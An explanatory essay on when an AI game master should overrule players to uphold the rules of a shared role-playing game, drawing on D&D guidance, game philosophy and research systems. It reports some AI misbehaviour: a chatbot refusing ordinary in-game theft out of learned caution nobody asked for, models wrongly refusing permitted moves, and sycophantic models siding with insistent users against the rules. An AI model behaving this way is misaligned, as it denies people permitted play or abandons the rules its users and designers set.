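# When an AI game master should overrule a player to keep the rules of a shared game

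## What a game master does and what it means to overrule a player

People play tabletop role-playing games mostly by talking. Each player controls one character in an imagined world. Another participant, the game master (GM), describes that world, plays everyone else in it, and decides what the players' actions lead to. The best-known example is Dungeons & Dragons (D&D), first published in 1974, whose rulebooks call the GM the Dungeon Master. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this job too, for single players and for groups. A player can type anything to the model, including things the rules forbid, and those rules may come from a publisher, the person hosting the game or the other players. It is then unclear when the model should do as the player says and when it should keep to the rules.

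In *At the Head of the Table*, White, LaLone and Mizer (2022) trace the GM's job back to Kriegsspiel, an 1812 war game for training officers. Two commanders, out of each other's sight, gave orders to a referee, who used dice to represent the accidents of war. In an American war-game manual of 1880, the referee was told to remember that "anything can be attempted", and in a simplified version from 1968, the referee settled all disagreements between players. Role-playing changed the job because D&D players mostly cooperate, so the GM has to supply their opposition and also judge fairly between the players and that opposition. The sociologist Gary Alan Fine, in a 1983 book on role-players, described the GM as "in theory omnipotent" but added that in practice the GM and the players construct the game jointly.

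### How play proceeds

D&D Beyond's *The Basics*, part of the official D&D rules, divides play into three steps that repeat. The GM describes the situation, starting with what the characters can perceive. The players say what their characters do. The GM then works out what happens and describes it, which often leaves the players with something new to decide.

Most of the refereeing happens in the third step. If a character wants to cross an empty room and open a door, the GM can say that the door opens without using a rule. If a lock or a guard stands in the way, the GM usually calls for a test, in which the player rolls a twenty-sided die, adds a number that reflects the character's ability, and needs to reach a certain total. Other rules limit how much a character can do at once. If the rule for a particular spell or magic item contradicts a general rule, the specific rule applies. When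 nobody is sure what should happen next, the GM decides how to apply the rules.

*Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* (Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) annotates a stretch of real play from the podcast *The Adventure Zone*. The GM describes a trail where bandits lurk and asks the three players to roll for perception. Two roll an eight and a six, and their characters notice nothing. The third rolls a twenty, which his bonus raises to 23, so the GM tells him that his character, Magnus, spots two dead horses in the road ahead. Magnus stops the wagon and silently warns the others, and goblins charge out of the woods. One player casts a spell at the nearest goblin and adds that the goblin takes six points of damage if it fails its saving throw (a roll to avoid the effect). The GM rolls for the goblin and describes it as close to death.

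That last exchange shows how hard it can be to separate saying what a character does from saying what happens. The player states the damage himself, and he is entitled to, because the rules fix what his spell does. D&D Beyond advises GMs that they can usually let players explain their own spells. The player leaves only whether the spell takes effect for the GM to decide.

### A language model in the GM's seat

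In 2022, the models that researchers tried could not do a game master's job alone. Callison-Burch and colleagues treated D&D as a dialogue task in which a model reads the last seven posts in a game and writes the next one. They trained versions of Google's LaMDA model on 896 games that people had played by taking turns on a web forum. The games had about 7,000 players and 58 million words. Six raters found that the trained models' posts made sense 86 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human players' posts. The raters read only single posts, and nobody played a game with the models.

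The models did worse at keeping track of the game. The researchers trained another version to record the state of play after each post, such as whether a fight was on and what each character was doing, and it got the whole record right only 58 percent of the time. They concluded that their models could not run a game, though a novice GM might borrow descriptions from them. For a referee, the weak record-keeping matters more than the models' good prose, since a model without an accurate record of which characters are dead cannot enforce rules about death.

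In CALYPSO, a system from 2023, a human GM stayed in charge while the model assisted by offering dialogue and information about the state of the game. The model produced many repetitions and hallucinations (invented facts), according to a review of earlier systems in *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026).

Their own system, also called CriticaLLM, has no human GM and uses two language models to run whole adventures under a simplified version of D&D. On their turn, players move their characters across a map and type what they want to do. The first model, the judge, receives this text along with a description of the room, what the character can see there and the current state of the game. It answers a set of questions about the move, then classifies it as valid or invalid. The system returns invalid moves to the player with an explanation and passes valid ones to the second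 model, which narrates the result using a plot summary and the last three phases of play. In a fight, the roll of a twenty-sided die determines whether the action succeeds.

The judge is there because Berlaimont and colleagues require a model acting as GM to detect and reject any action that breaks the rules. They have reason to doubt that a model will do so unaided, because language models are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the person they are talking to against the facts or the model's instructions.

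Any language model that does all or part of the GM's job is an AI referee, even if it is simpler than this one. Coté (2026), in *Using AI to play Role Playing Games*, counted 4,245 conversations about D&D he had held with general-purpose assistants since 2023, although by the second quarter of 2026 more than half of that activity was building tools for the game. D20 Adventures, an open-source platform with an AI game master, offers both solo and multiplayer games. The difference matters a good deal for refereeing, because granting a player's request for a free victory affects only that player in a solo game but changes the game for everyone else in a group.

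### Four players and five commands

Suppose that Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dara share an online dungeon that a language model runs. (The group and its game are invented.) The designer, meaning whoever wrote the rules before play began, set three rules:

- Treasure comes only from a fixed table, a list on which the referee rolls to see what a chest or a corpse holds.
- The dead stay dead.
- Nobody speaks for another player's character.

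The players have added a fourth rule banning spiders from the game. Each character goes by its player's name.

Ana begins with "I try to leap the chasm", which is an attempt because it leaves the result open. The referee calls for a roll, and if the roll is bad, the character falls. Ana may be disappointed, but the referee has not overruled her, because she asked only to try. To overrule a player is to give a command a different effect from the one the player asked for, or no effect at all. If a model acting as referee told Ana the chasm was too wide when the rules provide for a roll, it would have wrongly overruled her. This is a wrongful refusal, which means the referee blocks something the rules in force allow.

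Suppose Ana instead says, "I leap it and find the king's sword". This is a declared outcome because she states two results along with the attempt. The leap needs a roll, and the sword can come only from the treasure table. A model that simply writes the sword into the story makes the opposite error, a wrongful permission, in which the referee allows what the rules in force forbid. Developers already meet such commands. A Japanese trade report by 各務 (2026), *SpiralAI・佐々木雄一氏が語る「AIゲームマスター」の設計思想*, covers a talk by Sasaki of the company SpiralAI on designing an AI game master. Its headline includes the question of how the AI should judge a turn of events in which the enemy dragon suddenly explodes.

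A referee can accept part of such a sentence and reject the rest. It could let Ana roll for the leap and then roll on the table for whatever lies on the far side. That would still overrule her about the sword, but more gently than a flat no. A GM can also overrule from inside the story or let the action fail.

Chidi's command, "Ben hands me his ring", breaks the third rule because Ben is another player's character. If Ben were an innkeeper played by the model, the command would be one more declared outcome, and the model could decide whether he hands over the ring. The wording would be the same in both cases, so the model has to know who controls each character. It also cannot tell from Chidi's words whether Ben minds. He may have already agreed to the gift in a private message, or he may be about to lose the one item he cares about. At a human table, this is partly a matter of manners. D&D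 Beyond advises the GM to speak privately to a player who keeps telling others what their characters should do, and to ask that player to leave the group if the behaviour continues.

Dara, whose old companion died in the last session, announces that "the dead can now be revived". She phrases this as a fact about the imagined world, but it would change the rules from then on. Tabletop groups often change rules. D&D Beyond calls the results house rules and suggests that a GM first ask whether a new rule will improve the game and whether the players will like it. It recommends presenting the rule as an experiment and dropping it if it isn't fun. Dara has done none of this, and she speaks only for herself, though her rule would bind three other people and set aside something the designer wrote.

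The last command is Ben's, "please end this scene". He is speaking as himself and not as his character, so this is an out-of-game request. None of the four rules covers it, but official D&D guidance is unusually firm about such requests. Players should feel safe to say "stop" and pause the game, they need not explain why, and no debate should follow. The same guidance supports the group's ban on spiders, which it lists as a common example of a "hard limit", a topic that nobody may mention or describe during play. Hard limits are not open to negotiation.

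The hard part for a model is recognising the request, because a character in a dungeon cell might say nearly the same words to a jailer. To separate in-character from out-of-character speech in their data, Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from a second forum that keeps the two on different boards. Ben and his friends type everything into one window, so the model has only the wording and context to tell them apart. If it mistakes Ben's request for dialogue, it will continue the scene he wants to stop.

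### Game rules and content rules

A model may also turn a player down for reasons that have nothing to do with the game. In *Can Ethics Be Adjusted for Gameplay?*, a 2023 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer described a D&D bot that discouraged players from stealing. Theft is an ordinary move in D&D and can have consequences within the game, such as a fight with the victim. The bot ran on GPT-3.5, a model long since superseded. The programmer rewrote its instructions to say that the player may act dishonestly, that such acts may have consequences within the game, and that the bot should never warn the player about ethics. The bot then allowed the theft in about eight tries out of ten. He also found that an earlier warning, accidentally left in the conversation history, had made the bot more reluctant.

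The bot's objection came from caution the model had learned in training, and no designer or player had asked for it. AI companies also set deliberate limits on what their models will produce. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) introduced the latest version of the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A limit set by the company applies in every game, and Ana and her friends could not vote to lift it.

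Game rules enter at a lower level. The designer's three rules would typically reach the model in a developer message, which contains the application maker's instructions to the model and is normally hidden from users. The ban on spiders would come from the players. It resembles a content rule, and a company could impose a similar one, but it is a rule of this game because these four people adopted it and could drop it. Only refusals based on rules that a designer, a host or the players set for a particular game bear on when an AI referee should overrule a player. A model's refusal to write something its maker forbids in every setting is a matter of content policy, and the reasons for and against it are different.

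### Four answers

Tabletop practice and the writing about it suggest four answers, and Ana's sword shows how they differ. The first is that the player's wish should prevail, so the model should let her find the sword. The second is that the written rules should prevail, so she gets whatever the treasure table yields. The third is that the referee's judgment should prevail, so the model may grant, withhold or replace the sword, depending on what would make the better game. The fourth is that the agreement of the table, meaning everyone who plays the game together, should prevail, so the answer depends on what Ana, Ben, Chidi and Dara have accepted or would accept if the model asked them.

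## The view that the player's wish should prevail

If Ana plays alone, letting her have the king's sword doesn't obviously hurt anyone. She plays for enjoyment, she knows better than a language model what she enjoys, and letting her decide fits OpenAI's stated aim of maximising user autonomy. She may have fought through forty rooms already and find the forty-first tedious. Ian Bicking, a software developer who has built several role-playing experiments on language models, asks "who cares?" if someone playing alone tricks such a game into giving them what they want. In his view, they can enjoy the trick if it is fun and will move on if it is boring.

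Human GMs often prepare long adventures and want to see them played. The Ludite's *On Narrative Power*, an essay critical of how D&D distributes authority, describes GMs who drag wandering players back to the prepared story. But when a model has just made up a dungeon, a solo player can ignore it without wasting anyone's preparation.

A wrongful refusal is also worse for a solo player than a wrongful permission. The refusal interrupts play at once, but if Ana regrets having the sword, she can throw it into the chasm. A narrator that always complies will often allow things it shouldn't but will never wrongly refuse, which may be a good tradeoff when only one person is playing.

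Performers in improvised theatre make stories by agreement. They follow a rule known as "yes, and", under which each accepts what a partner has established and adds to it. A refusal stops the scene because it removes an assumption everyone has been building on. The Ludite argues that D&D players need some control of this kind over the story. A player who finds an ominous ring leaves it alone, not knowing whether it will begin an adventure or kill the character on the spot. The player might pick it up if they could settle in advance how bad the consequences would be. If that is right, players with more power would sometimes use it to get their characters into trouble. The essay supports this with argument and experience of play, but has no data.

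But "yes, and" applies to the player as well as the narrator. Improvisers may not cancel what somebody else has established or redo a line. Once the narrator has put a chasm in front of Ana, a performer in her place would accept it. She could add a sword on the far side, but she could not announce that the ground had been flat all along. Improvisers also follow rules that make a scene harder. In a game called Alphabet, each new line must begin with the next letter of the alphabet, and Yaruki Zero Games' *Tools for Dreaming* (2018) observes that this produces something more coherent than just telling performers to improvise.

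### How AI Dungeon gives the player the last word

The company Latitude built its 2019 text adventure AI Dungeon on the player's freedom to type anything. Its co-founder Nick Walton said in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) that developers of traditional games must make every piece by hand, which limits the characters and quests they can offer. Latitude tells players in its *AI Dungeon Guidebook* that they are both the main character and the director of the story, and that "anything you can type, you can do".

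In AI Dungeon, players choose how each message enters the story. Say mode presents the text as speech. Do mode usually puts it into the second person, so the model receives "Enter the throne room" as "You enter the throne room". Story mode adds the text almost exactly as the player typed it. According to Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, the system treats Story text the same as the model's own output, and players can use this mode to force events or write what other characters do.

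If Ana typed her sentence about the sword in Do mode, the model would receive something like "You leap it and find the king's sword". Nothing checks whether she clears the chasm. The model simply continues a story in which she already has the sword. It might still write that the sword is a fake, but Ana could then press Retry for another version, erase the passage, or edit it and have the story continue from her correction.

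People who write scenarios for AI Dungeon can add some rules by attaching scripts, and Latitude's *New Player Guide* mentions scripts that simulate dice rolls. Dice do little to limit the player, though, if the player can repeat the roll. Suppose Ana needs 15 or more on a twenty-sided die to clear the chasm, a 30 percent chance. If she can try again after every failure, her chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, in five tries and about 97 percent in ten. Bicking had a similar problem in his own game, where players could repeat an ambitious action until the dice or the model's estimate of its difficulty favoured them. He notes that human GMs stop this because they remember the earlier attempts and get annoyed.

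Latitude's AI Dungeon had attracted millions of players by 2026, according to the company's April 2026 announcement, *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*. The announcement introduced Voyage, a second product that handles rules differently. Software separate from the language model tracks health, possessions, money and geography and enforces the rules. Latitude calls it an "impartial Game Master" and contrasts it with the "agreeable improvisation" of most AI systems, though one of the company's investors says in the announcement that players have always wanted to be the author. Latitude, which has perhaps the longest experience of a compliant narrator, evidently expects some players to want a stricter one, but a press release cannot show that the rule-keeping works.

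### Suits's definition of playing a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave an account of games that explains why they might. Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, built his definition from four parts, and he developed it at book length in *The Grasshopper* (1978):

- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is the ball being in the hole. For Ana, it is a story in which her character holds the king's sword.
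- The lusory means are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit. Ana can attempt things, roll dice and take what the treasure table yields.
- The constitutive rules prohibit more efficient ways of reaching the goal in favour of less efficient ones.
- The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of those rules just so that the activity they make possible can take place.

Suits briefly defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In a text game, the most efficient way to get anything is to type that you have it. To turn the search for a sword into a game, the rules must therefore first forbid players from typing that they have it.

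A runner who cuts across the infield may cross the finish line first, but he has not won the race. Similarly, if the model simply writes the sword into the story, Ana reaches the prelusory goal but doesn't win, because winning requires keeping to the permitted means. Suits goes further and holds that "if no means whatever are ruled out, then the game ceases to exist". On this view, if the narrator treats everything Ana says as true, she still has a story but is no longer playing a game.

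The objection still allows some concessions. Suits accepts that people learning a difficult game often agree to relax its rules, and he warns designers that prohibiting too much can also make a game impossible. If Ana asks for an easier leap and the model lowers the number she needs from 15 to 8, she still has an obstacle to overcome.

Ana might also keep the power to cancel obstacles and choose not to use it. In EN World's *Why do RPGs have rules?*, a forum discussion from 2023, one contributor applied Suits's idea to GMs who count as players themselves. He argued that anyone in that position with authority over the rules needs a lusory attitude that stops them from waving all the obstacles aside. A player of AI Dungeon needs the same attitude. Ana can leave the Erase button alone, much as a chess player could lift her opponent's king off the board but doesn't. However, she then has to referee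 herself, and she might have wanted the model to do that.

Role-playing designers have a related rule of thumb, the Czege principle, named after the designer Paul Czege. It holds that play falls flat when the same person writes both a character's trouble and its solution. If Ana invents both the chasm and the bridge over it, nothing about the crossing can surprise her. The principle is an observation from play and has exceptions, since novelists write both halves and many enjoy it. But solo role-players, who have nobody to overrule them, often arrange for something else to supply the trouble. Bicking describes journaling games, usually for one player, in which the player repeatedly rolls dice on tables of events and writes about the results. He thinks much of their appeal comes from the unexpected combinations.

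### Players who would rather have a story

Suits's argument establishes that Ana has stopped playing one game, but she may be happy to have stopped. In *The Forms and Fluidity of Game Play*, Nguyen distinguishes striving play, in which people take on obstacles for the sake of overcoming them, from make-believe play, in which they want the imaginative experience itself. People usually play D&D in both ways at once, and Nguyen argues that the player, not the game's design, determines the mixture. Someone who begins by striving may become interested in a turn of the story and switch to make-believe play. Many computer game players set the difficulty very low or use cheats to see how the story goes.

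Nguyen supports the distinction by showing that the two kinds of play go wrong in different ways. A D&D player who secretly adds gold to her character sheet is cheating, but she doesn't disturb the imagined world. A player who constantly demands rules clarifications ruins that world for everybody without breaking any rule. An AI referee could do the same while trying to prevent cheating. If Ana wants to imagine being the lost heir to the throne, lecturing her on the treasure table does more damage than letting her have the sword.

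Suits did not accept this division. He treated a children's game of cops and robbers as a kind of improvised acting, in which players try to keep the story going as long as they can within the limits of its genre. Nguyen replies that children often choose a dramatic death that ends the story, which would be odd if they were trying to prolong it. *Suits on make-believe games* (Tillman, 2025) defends Suits against Nguyen and the philosopher Thomas Hurka. The disagreement makes little difference to Ana's case. Even if make-believe has obstacles of its own, they need not include a designer's rule about treasure, and a player absorbed in the story may not care about that rule.

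Granting the sword is a reasonable default for a solo player who has said nothing about the rules, but it is harder to justify for one who has asked the game master to enforce them.

### When the player has asked for hard rules

Suppose that Ana, still alone, began the evening by typing, "Keep to the rules, even if I complain." An hour later she declares that she has found the sword. The model cannot satisfy both of her wishes. If it always follows the latest message, it will grant her the sword. But such a model can never provide a strict game to players who want one, however sincerely they ask, because their first impatient message will override that request.

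In a dialogue by Suits, Smith wants to travel from A to C. The quickest way is through B, but a rule forbids it. He asks Jones, who is also on his way to C, to sign a petition against the rule. Jones refuses because he has no particular interest in being at C. He is in a race, and he wants to get from A to C before his rival does, without going through B. Driving him through B as a favour would deprive him of what he wanted. If Ana is like Jones, a sword that appears on command is not what she wanted.

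Unlike Jones, who never changes his mind, Ana may have changed hers. The case for her later wish is that she now knows how the strict game feels, which she could only guess an hour ago. Nobody else is relying on her promise, so she can release herself from it. She can also close the program at any time, so refusing to let her change the game may only lead her to quit.

On the other side, when Ana gave her first instruction, she expected to complain later and asked the model not to give in. She wanted obstacles for their difficulty, which is also what makes them tempting to skip. Her declaring one outcome, perhaps in frustration, is weak evidence that she no longer wants the kind of game she chose.

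The best way to respect both of Ana's wishes is to leave her free to cancel the treasure rule, but let her earlier wish determine how she can do it. She should be able to cancel it by saying "I'm tired of the treasure rule, let's drop it," because she is then speaking about the game and has plainly changed her mind, but not by saying "I find the king's sword." If the model can't tell whether she means to cancel the rule, it can ask her once, which takes a few seconds. Without an arrangement like this, the model will tend to follow the later wish. Bicking finds that language models carry out almost any task they receive, however improbable, and their training also makes them sycophantic, which pushes them in the same direction.

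### The five commands

This version of the view handles all five commands when there is only one player. "I try to leap the chasm" asks for an uncertain result, so a narrator that describes a perfect landing without a roll has not done what the player wanted. How the model should respond to the sword command depends on what she has said about the rules. If the model plays Ben, it can let him hand over his ring. If she says that the dead can now be revived, the model can adopt the new rule, though it should check that she means it if she earlier asked for strict rules. If she asks to end the scene, the model should end it.

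Ana's leap still causes no difficulty when the others join her, but her claim to the sword does. Suppose all four players have been hunting for it for three sessions. Her sentence ends the search for everyone, and Ben might reply that the sword is a forgery, or Chidi that he took it before she landed. A model that obeys each player's wish in turn will give the sword to whoever types last, and if all four can edit its text, no event in the story is settled while more than one of them keeps editing.

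Chidi's command about the ring sets his wish directly against Ben's, if Ben wants to keep it. Dara's announcement harms the other players less obviously. Ben may have turned down a fight last week because death was permanent, and Ana may have used her best potion to keep someone alive. If Dara were playing alone, she could release herself from a rule she had accepted, but she cannot release the three other players from it.

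The principle that a player's wish should prevail is hard to apply even when Ben types "please end this scene", because Ana might type "no, keep going" a second later. Under the official D&D guidance, Ben's request prevails, and for good reason, since continuing could distress him while stopping would only take away some of Ana's fun. But that reason depends on comparing what the two players stand to lose, because the principle itself applies equally to both of them.

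Bicking accepts people bending their own solo games, but thinks that with other players "this probably won't do", except perhaps in a close-knit group. Friends may already know what the others will enjoy, but other groups often do not. Nguyen cites the game designer Ron Edwards, who traced much of the friction he saw in role-playing groups to players wanting different things without realising it. Some wanted an emotionally engaging story, some wanted fair competition under stable rules, and others wanted to work out realistically how an imagined society would behave. A model that gave each of them what they asked for would be changing the one world they all share. Voting would not solve this problem either, because Ana, Chidi and Dara could vote to give away Ben's ring.

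## The view that the written rules should prevail

The designer wrote the dungeon's three rules before Ana wanted a sword or Ben had a ring to lose, and the rules are the same for all four players. An AI referee that simply applied them would not have to weigh one player's wish against another's. The rules would also limit the referee, which could not give Ana a sword that the treasure table did not yield, or drop her into the chasm without a roll just because a fall would make a better scene.

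Players can plan only if they know the rules will hold. Ben turned down last week's fight because dead characters stay dead under the game's rules. If the game master would have revived his character anyway, he missed the fight for nothing. Fixed rules also protect players who are bad at getting their way. A model prone to sycophancy will tend to give more to someone who insists than to someone who accepts the first answer, but a treasure table gives both the same odds.

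### Rules and the game they produce

Ron Edwards argued in his essay "System Does Matter" that rules directly affect the story and the fun that result. He had heard for almost 20 years that any set of rules can work given the right GM, and he replied, "I flatly disagree." The *Articles* index of The Forge, a website for independent designers that Edwards moderated, dates the essay to July 1999. According to Modern Mythology's *Rules in Practice, part 4*, many people at the time asked why groups should have to bend or ignore the rules of big games such as D&D to have a good evening. If Edwards is right, a group that wants a different experience needs different rules more than a forgiving GM.

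*Reflections on RPG Rules* has an example close to Ana's chasm. Its author cannot recall jumping heights ever being more than a minor detail in hundreds of hours of play. The rules of another game, Lasers and Feelings, fill only a few paragraphs, half of them about social interactions. The author thinks adding one paragraph on jumping would almost turn it into a game about jumping over tall obstacles.

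A designer who limits treasure to what is listed in a table is deciding what the players will spend their time on. If one player gets the king's sword by announcing that she has it, another has a reason to announce a shield, and searching rooms becomes the slow way to find equipment. One exception may do little harm, but players learn from it. However, the argument depends on the group wanting the game the designer made. A referee who follows the rules faithfully will give the group a dull evening if the rules produce one.

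Apocalypse World, a role-playing game by Vincent and Meguey Baker, applies this reasoning to the GM, whom it calls the Master of Ceremonies (MC). Rulebooks traditionally give GMs advice, but the Bakers describe one way of running their game and tell the MC to "follow these as rules". In *34. MC, Apocalypse world's GM* (2017), part of The Daily Apocalypse's commentary on the game, Jason D'Angelo explains why the players' rules depend on the MC's. When a player rolls for a risky action, the rules set the effects of a seven to nine and of a ten or more. On a lower roll, the MC may make one move of her own, as hard as she likes, so a player who doesn't know what the MC may do knows only half of what the roll involves.

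The Daily Apocalypse's *35. Mc's agenda* (2017) reproduces the three goals the MC must pursue, which are to make the world seem real, make the characters' lives "not boring", and play to find out what happens. Under the rules in The Daily Apocalypse's *36. always say* (2017), she must also always say what the game's principles, its rules, her preparation and honesty demand. Players say what their characters say and "undertake to do", and the MC says everything else about the world. Ana may therefore undertake the leap but may not declare that she finds the sword, and Chidi may not hand over Ben's ring. Players are also entitled to the full benefits of their rolls, and the MC may not cheat them of a success because it spoils her plans.

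A designer could put all of this in a developer message, and a language model could try to follow it. But nobody can check "what honesty demands" the way they can check a die roll, so binding the referee to principles still leaves it a lot to interpret. The approach also has critics among designers. One of them, writing at Gameplaywright, welcomed explicit instruction for GMs but felt that Apocalypse World was ordering him to withhold good techniques to suit somebody else's taste. Vincent Baker himself later put the point more softly, in remarks that The Daily Apocalypse quotes, saying that no amount of "always say" will produce the behaviour if a GM doesn't accept the game's goals.

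### Characters that travel between tables

The case for strictness is strongest in organised play, where publishers let players take the same character from one GM to another, in shops, at conventions and online. If a lenient GM gives Ana the king's sword on Monday, she brings it to a table of strangers on Thursday. Fights that the designer balanced for ordinary weapons become easy, and players who earned their equipment under the rules have less to do.

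D&D's programme is the Adventurers League. In its 2017 answers to common questions, the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, banned house rules and made the GM "the final arbiter of any ambiguities". Older League guides, which The Legitimate Business quotes, still gave GMs some control over difficulty by letting them add or remove monsters that suited the adventure. The current guides, version 2026.2, took effect in November 2025. According to D&D Beyond, the GM's guide includes rules for awarding magic items.

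Paizo, which publishes the rival game Pathfinder, used to forbid GMs in its programme to change the difficulty of a skill check or, unless the adventure told them to, the number of monsters. In Paizo's *Revising "Run as Written"*, the company's organised play coordinator, Alex Speidel, proposed a looser list:

- GMs must include the major plot points, apart from encounters that are optional or that the players bypass. They must run fights "without deliberately increasing difficulty" and keep skill checks in place "while allowing for creative player solutions".
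- GMs may fix obvious errors, use other maps, and change how an enemy looks to avoid phobias, provided its statistics stay the same.
- GMs must not change how players' items, spells and skills work, ban legal character options, or add encounters "with mechanical weight or influence".

The volunteer who leads the guide's writing team, who posts as Petronius, announced in *Petronius's page* that version 6.02 of the guide included the revisions. The list is now headed "Permitted Table Adjustments", and "Run Prudently" has replaced "Run as Written".

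Speidel argued that GMs should run adventures "not as written, but as intended", because adventures contain mistakes, such as two large oozes in a room too small to hold them. GMs who replied to him described problems the older rule had caused. One had run a fight in which the last enemy had a single hit point left and the players missed it for three rounds, which nobody enjoyed. A regional organiser disagreed, saying that one of the programme's hallmarks was that players got the same game at any table. The organiser did not want to hear that one group had fought tigers and another wolves.

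Another GM asked whether Speidel had meant to forbid "changing" the difficulty and not just "increasing" it. Speidel answered that he had chosen "increasing" deliberately. Paizo's GMs may therefore make a fight easier but not harder. This allows some inequality between tables to protect players from the person with the most power over them. GMs may not change treasure, which players keep after the game, whereas an easier fight mostly affects the people playing it. When someone proposed an explicit ban on changing an adventure's rewards, Speidel doubted that anything so obvious needed stating.

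An AI referee could apply the same distinction to the ban on spiders in Ana's group. It could replace the designer's giant spider with a giant beetle that has identical statistics, which would preserve the fight while respecting the ban.

Ana and her friends, however, play in a closed dungeon. If all four want Dara's companion back, nobody at another table is harmed, so the case for "the dead stay dead" has to depend on how the rule benefits the four players.

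### Software that keeps the rules

The most literal way to apply written rules is to turn them into a program. Ordinary software stores the state of the game and rolls the dice, so players cannot change a roll by pleading with the language model, which only interprets what they type and narrates the results.

*You Have Thirteen Hours in Which to Solve the Labyrinth* (Song, Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested an early version of this arrangement with GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The game, based on Jim Henson's film *Labyrinth*, gives the players 13 hours to cross a maze. When a character tries something risky, the GM sets a difficulty number and the player has to match or beat it on a six-sided die. A relevant talent lets the player roll two dice and keep the higher, while a relevant flaw makes them roll two and keep the lower.

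GPT-4 could call 14 functions, which are small programs that a model runs by naming them and filling in the details. One function rolled dice. The other 13 changed the recorded state of the game, for instance by adding an item to an inventory or creating a new character. A turn went as follows:

1. The software sent GPT-4 the players' messages, the recorded state, relevant rules and descriptions of the functions.
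2. GPT-4 decided whether it needed a function. If so, it chose one and filled in the details, such as who was acting and how difficult the task was.
3. The software ran the function and added the result to the conversation.
4. GPT-4 read the result, then either called another function or told the players what had happened.

In one example, a player tries to drink a "Super Speed potion" but owns only a "Super Strength potion", so the function for using items fails. The same check would stop Ana from swinging a sword she doesn't have, but the model could still give her one, because the function that adds items, as Song and colleagues describe it, does not check where an item came from. To enforce the treasure rule, a programmer would have to make a roll on the table the only way to add new treasure to the game.

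Song and colleagues compared six versions of the game master on 24 scenes, in which GPT-4 also played the four players. Seven people rated the game master's responses from 1 to 5 on consistency, which meant fitting what had already happened, and reliability, which meant following the rules and rejecting invalid moves.

| Version of the game master | Consistency | Reliability | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
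| Dice function and state functions | 4.38 | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Dice function only | 3.89 | 3.56 | 3.33 |
| State functions only | 3.42 | 3.31 | 3.47 |
| No functions; the recorded state never changes | 3.50 | 3.47 | 2.92 |
| No functions; GPT-4 rewrites the state itself | 3.67 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| No functions; the state may drop out of the model's view | 3.65 | 3.79 | 3.36 |

The full version did best on all three measures, and its lead in consistency over every version without functions was larger than chance would be likely to produce. Reliability matters more for a referee, but the evidence for the full version's advantage there is much weaker. The version in the last row, which had neither functions nor a maintained state, scored almost as well on reliability. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would appear about 74 percent of the time.

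The raters may also have mistaken strictness for accuracy. In one transcript, a player offers a friend his enchanted quill, and the game master wrongly refuses, saying the player doesn't own one. The rater still gave the response full marks for reliability. Song and colleagues concede that the measure was unclear.

They also ran 30 short tests with known correct answers to check whether the game state was right after a stretch of play. The full version got 42 percent right and the version with only state functions got 46 percent, compared with 27 percent when GPT-4 rewrote the state itself. Even with functions, more than half the updates were wrong. Newer models probably choose functions more accurately.

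Better record-keeping would not have prevented one mistake in the version with only the dice function. A character named Kyle wants to persuade a troll to give up a golden key that it is using as a toothpick, and Carl offers to help by listening to the troll pick its teeth. The game master accepts the players' offers of help. The model sets the difficulty at 3, although one of the players had put it at 5, and the software rolls the die correctly. On a single die, the lower difficulty raises the chance of success from one in three to two in three. The rater found Carl's help ridiculous and gave the response the lowest mark.

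*PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system meant to let players try things that no programmer had foreseen. In most earlier systems, players could take only the actions whose effects programmers had written out in advance. PAYADOR accepts any action and uses a model, Google's Gemini, only to predict what would change in the world as a result. The software stores exact data on a few matters, such as who carries what and which passages are blocked, and keeps other details as free text. It sends Gemini a description of what the character can see or reach, receives a list of changes in a fixed format, and applies them.

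Góngora and colleagues had seen in AI Dungeon why such a record was needed. In April 2024, a player who had only a pistol and a police badge tried to take out a bazooka, and the game replied that there wasn't one. When the player then typed that they were taking the bazooka from the right pocket of their bag, the game gave it to them.

In PAYADOR, a player with no bazooka typed that she was leaving hers on the floor. Gemini predicted that it would fall there, but the software found no bazooka in her inventory and left the game state unchanged. The player still read "Bazooka falls on the floor", because the system narrated Gemini's prediction. In a shared game, if everyone read that Ana had found the king's sword when she hadn't, they might plan around it until she tried to use it. The narrator should therefore receive only changes that the software has accepted.

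Gemini also let a player walk into a locked kitchen without a key. PAYADOR recorded that the passage was blocked but relied on Gemini to determine whether the player had opened it, so the software had no basis for rejecting the move.

*An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation* (Spendlove and Kline, 2026) describes a dungeon game in which a language model decides the results of combat. Ordinary code handles movement and inventory. For a fight, the game sends descriptions of both sides to Meta's Llama 3.3, which narrates the exchange and rates the damage to each side in words from "none" to "fatal". Code then converts the words into lost health. The designer does not have to write separate rules for every monster. The results were often sensible, with the player doing more damage to weak enemies than to strong ones and fighting worse when injured.

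However, in ten runs of each test fight, the player always did some damage and never took more than medium damage, even against "a huge, indestructible granite construct". Spendlove and Kline had not asked the model to protect the player, and they describe the result as the model's own bias towards player success. Their prompt may have contributed, since in its first sample fight a knight wins the exchange unhurt. Replacing a small knife with a massive dragon-slaying sword also did not have the effect they expected. If Ana won the king's sword fairly in a game like this, it might not help her.

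### What the rules leave open

Players can attempt anything, as the American war-game manual of 1880 reminded its referees, but no rulebook covers everything. Some GMs forbid whatever the rules don't mention. In *Scenario as written*, a player with two decades of experience in organised play recalls many GMs refusing an attempt because the adventure didn't provide for it. An AI referee that did this would wrongly refuse players' attempts while appearing to keep the rules.

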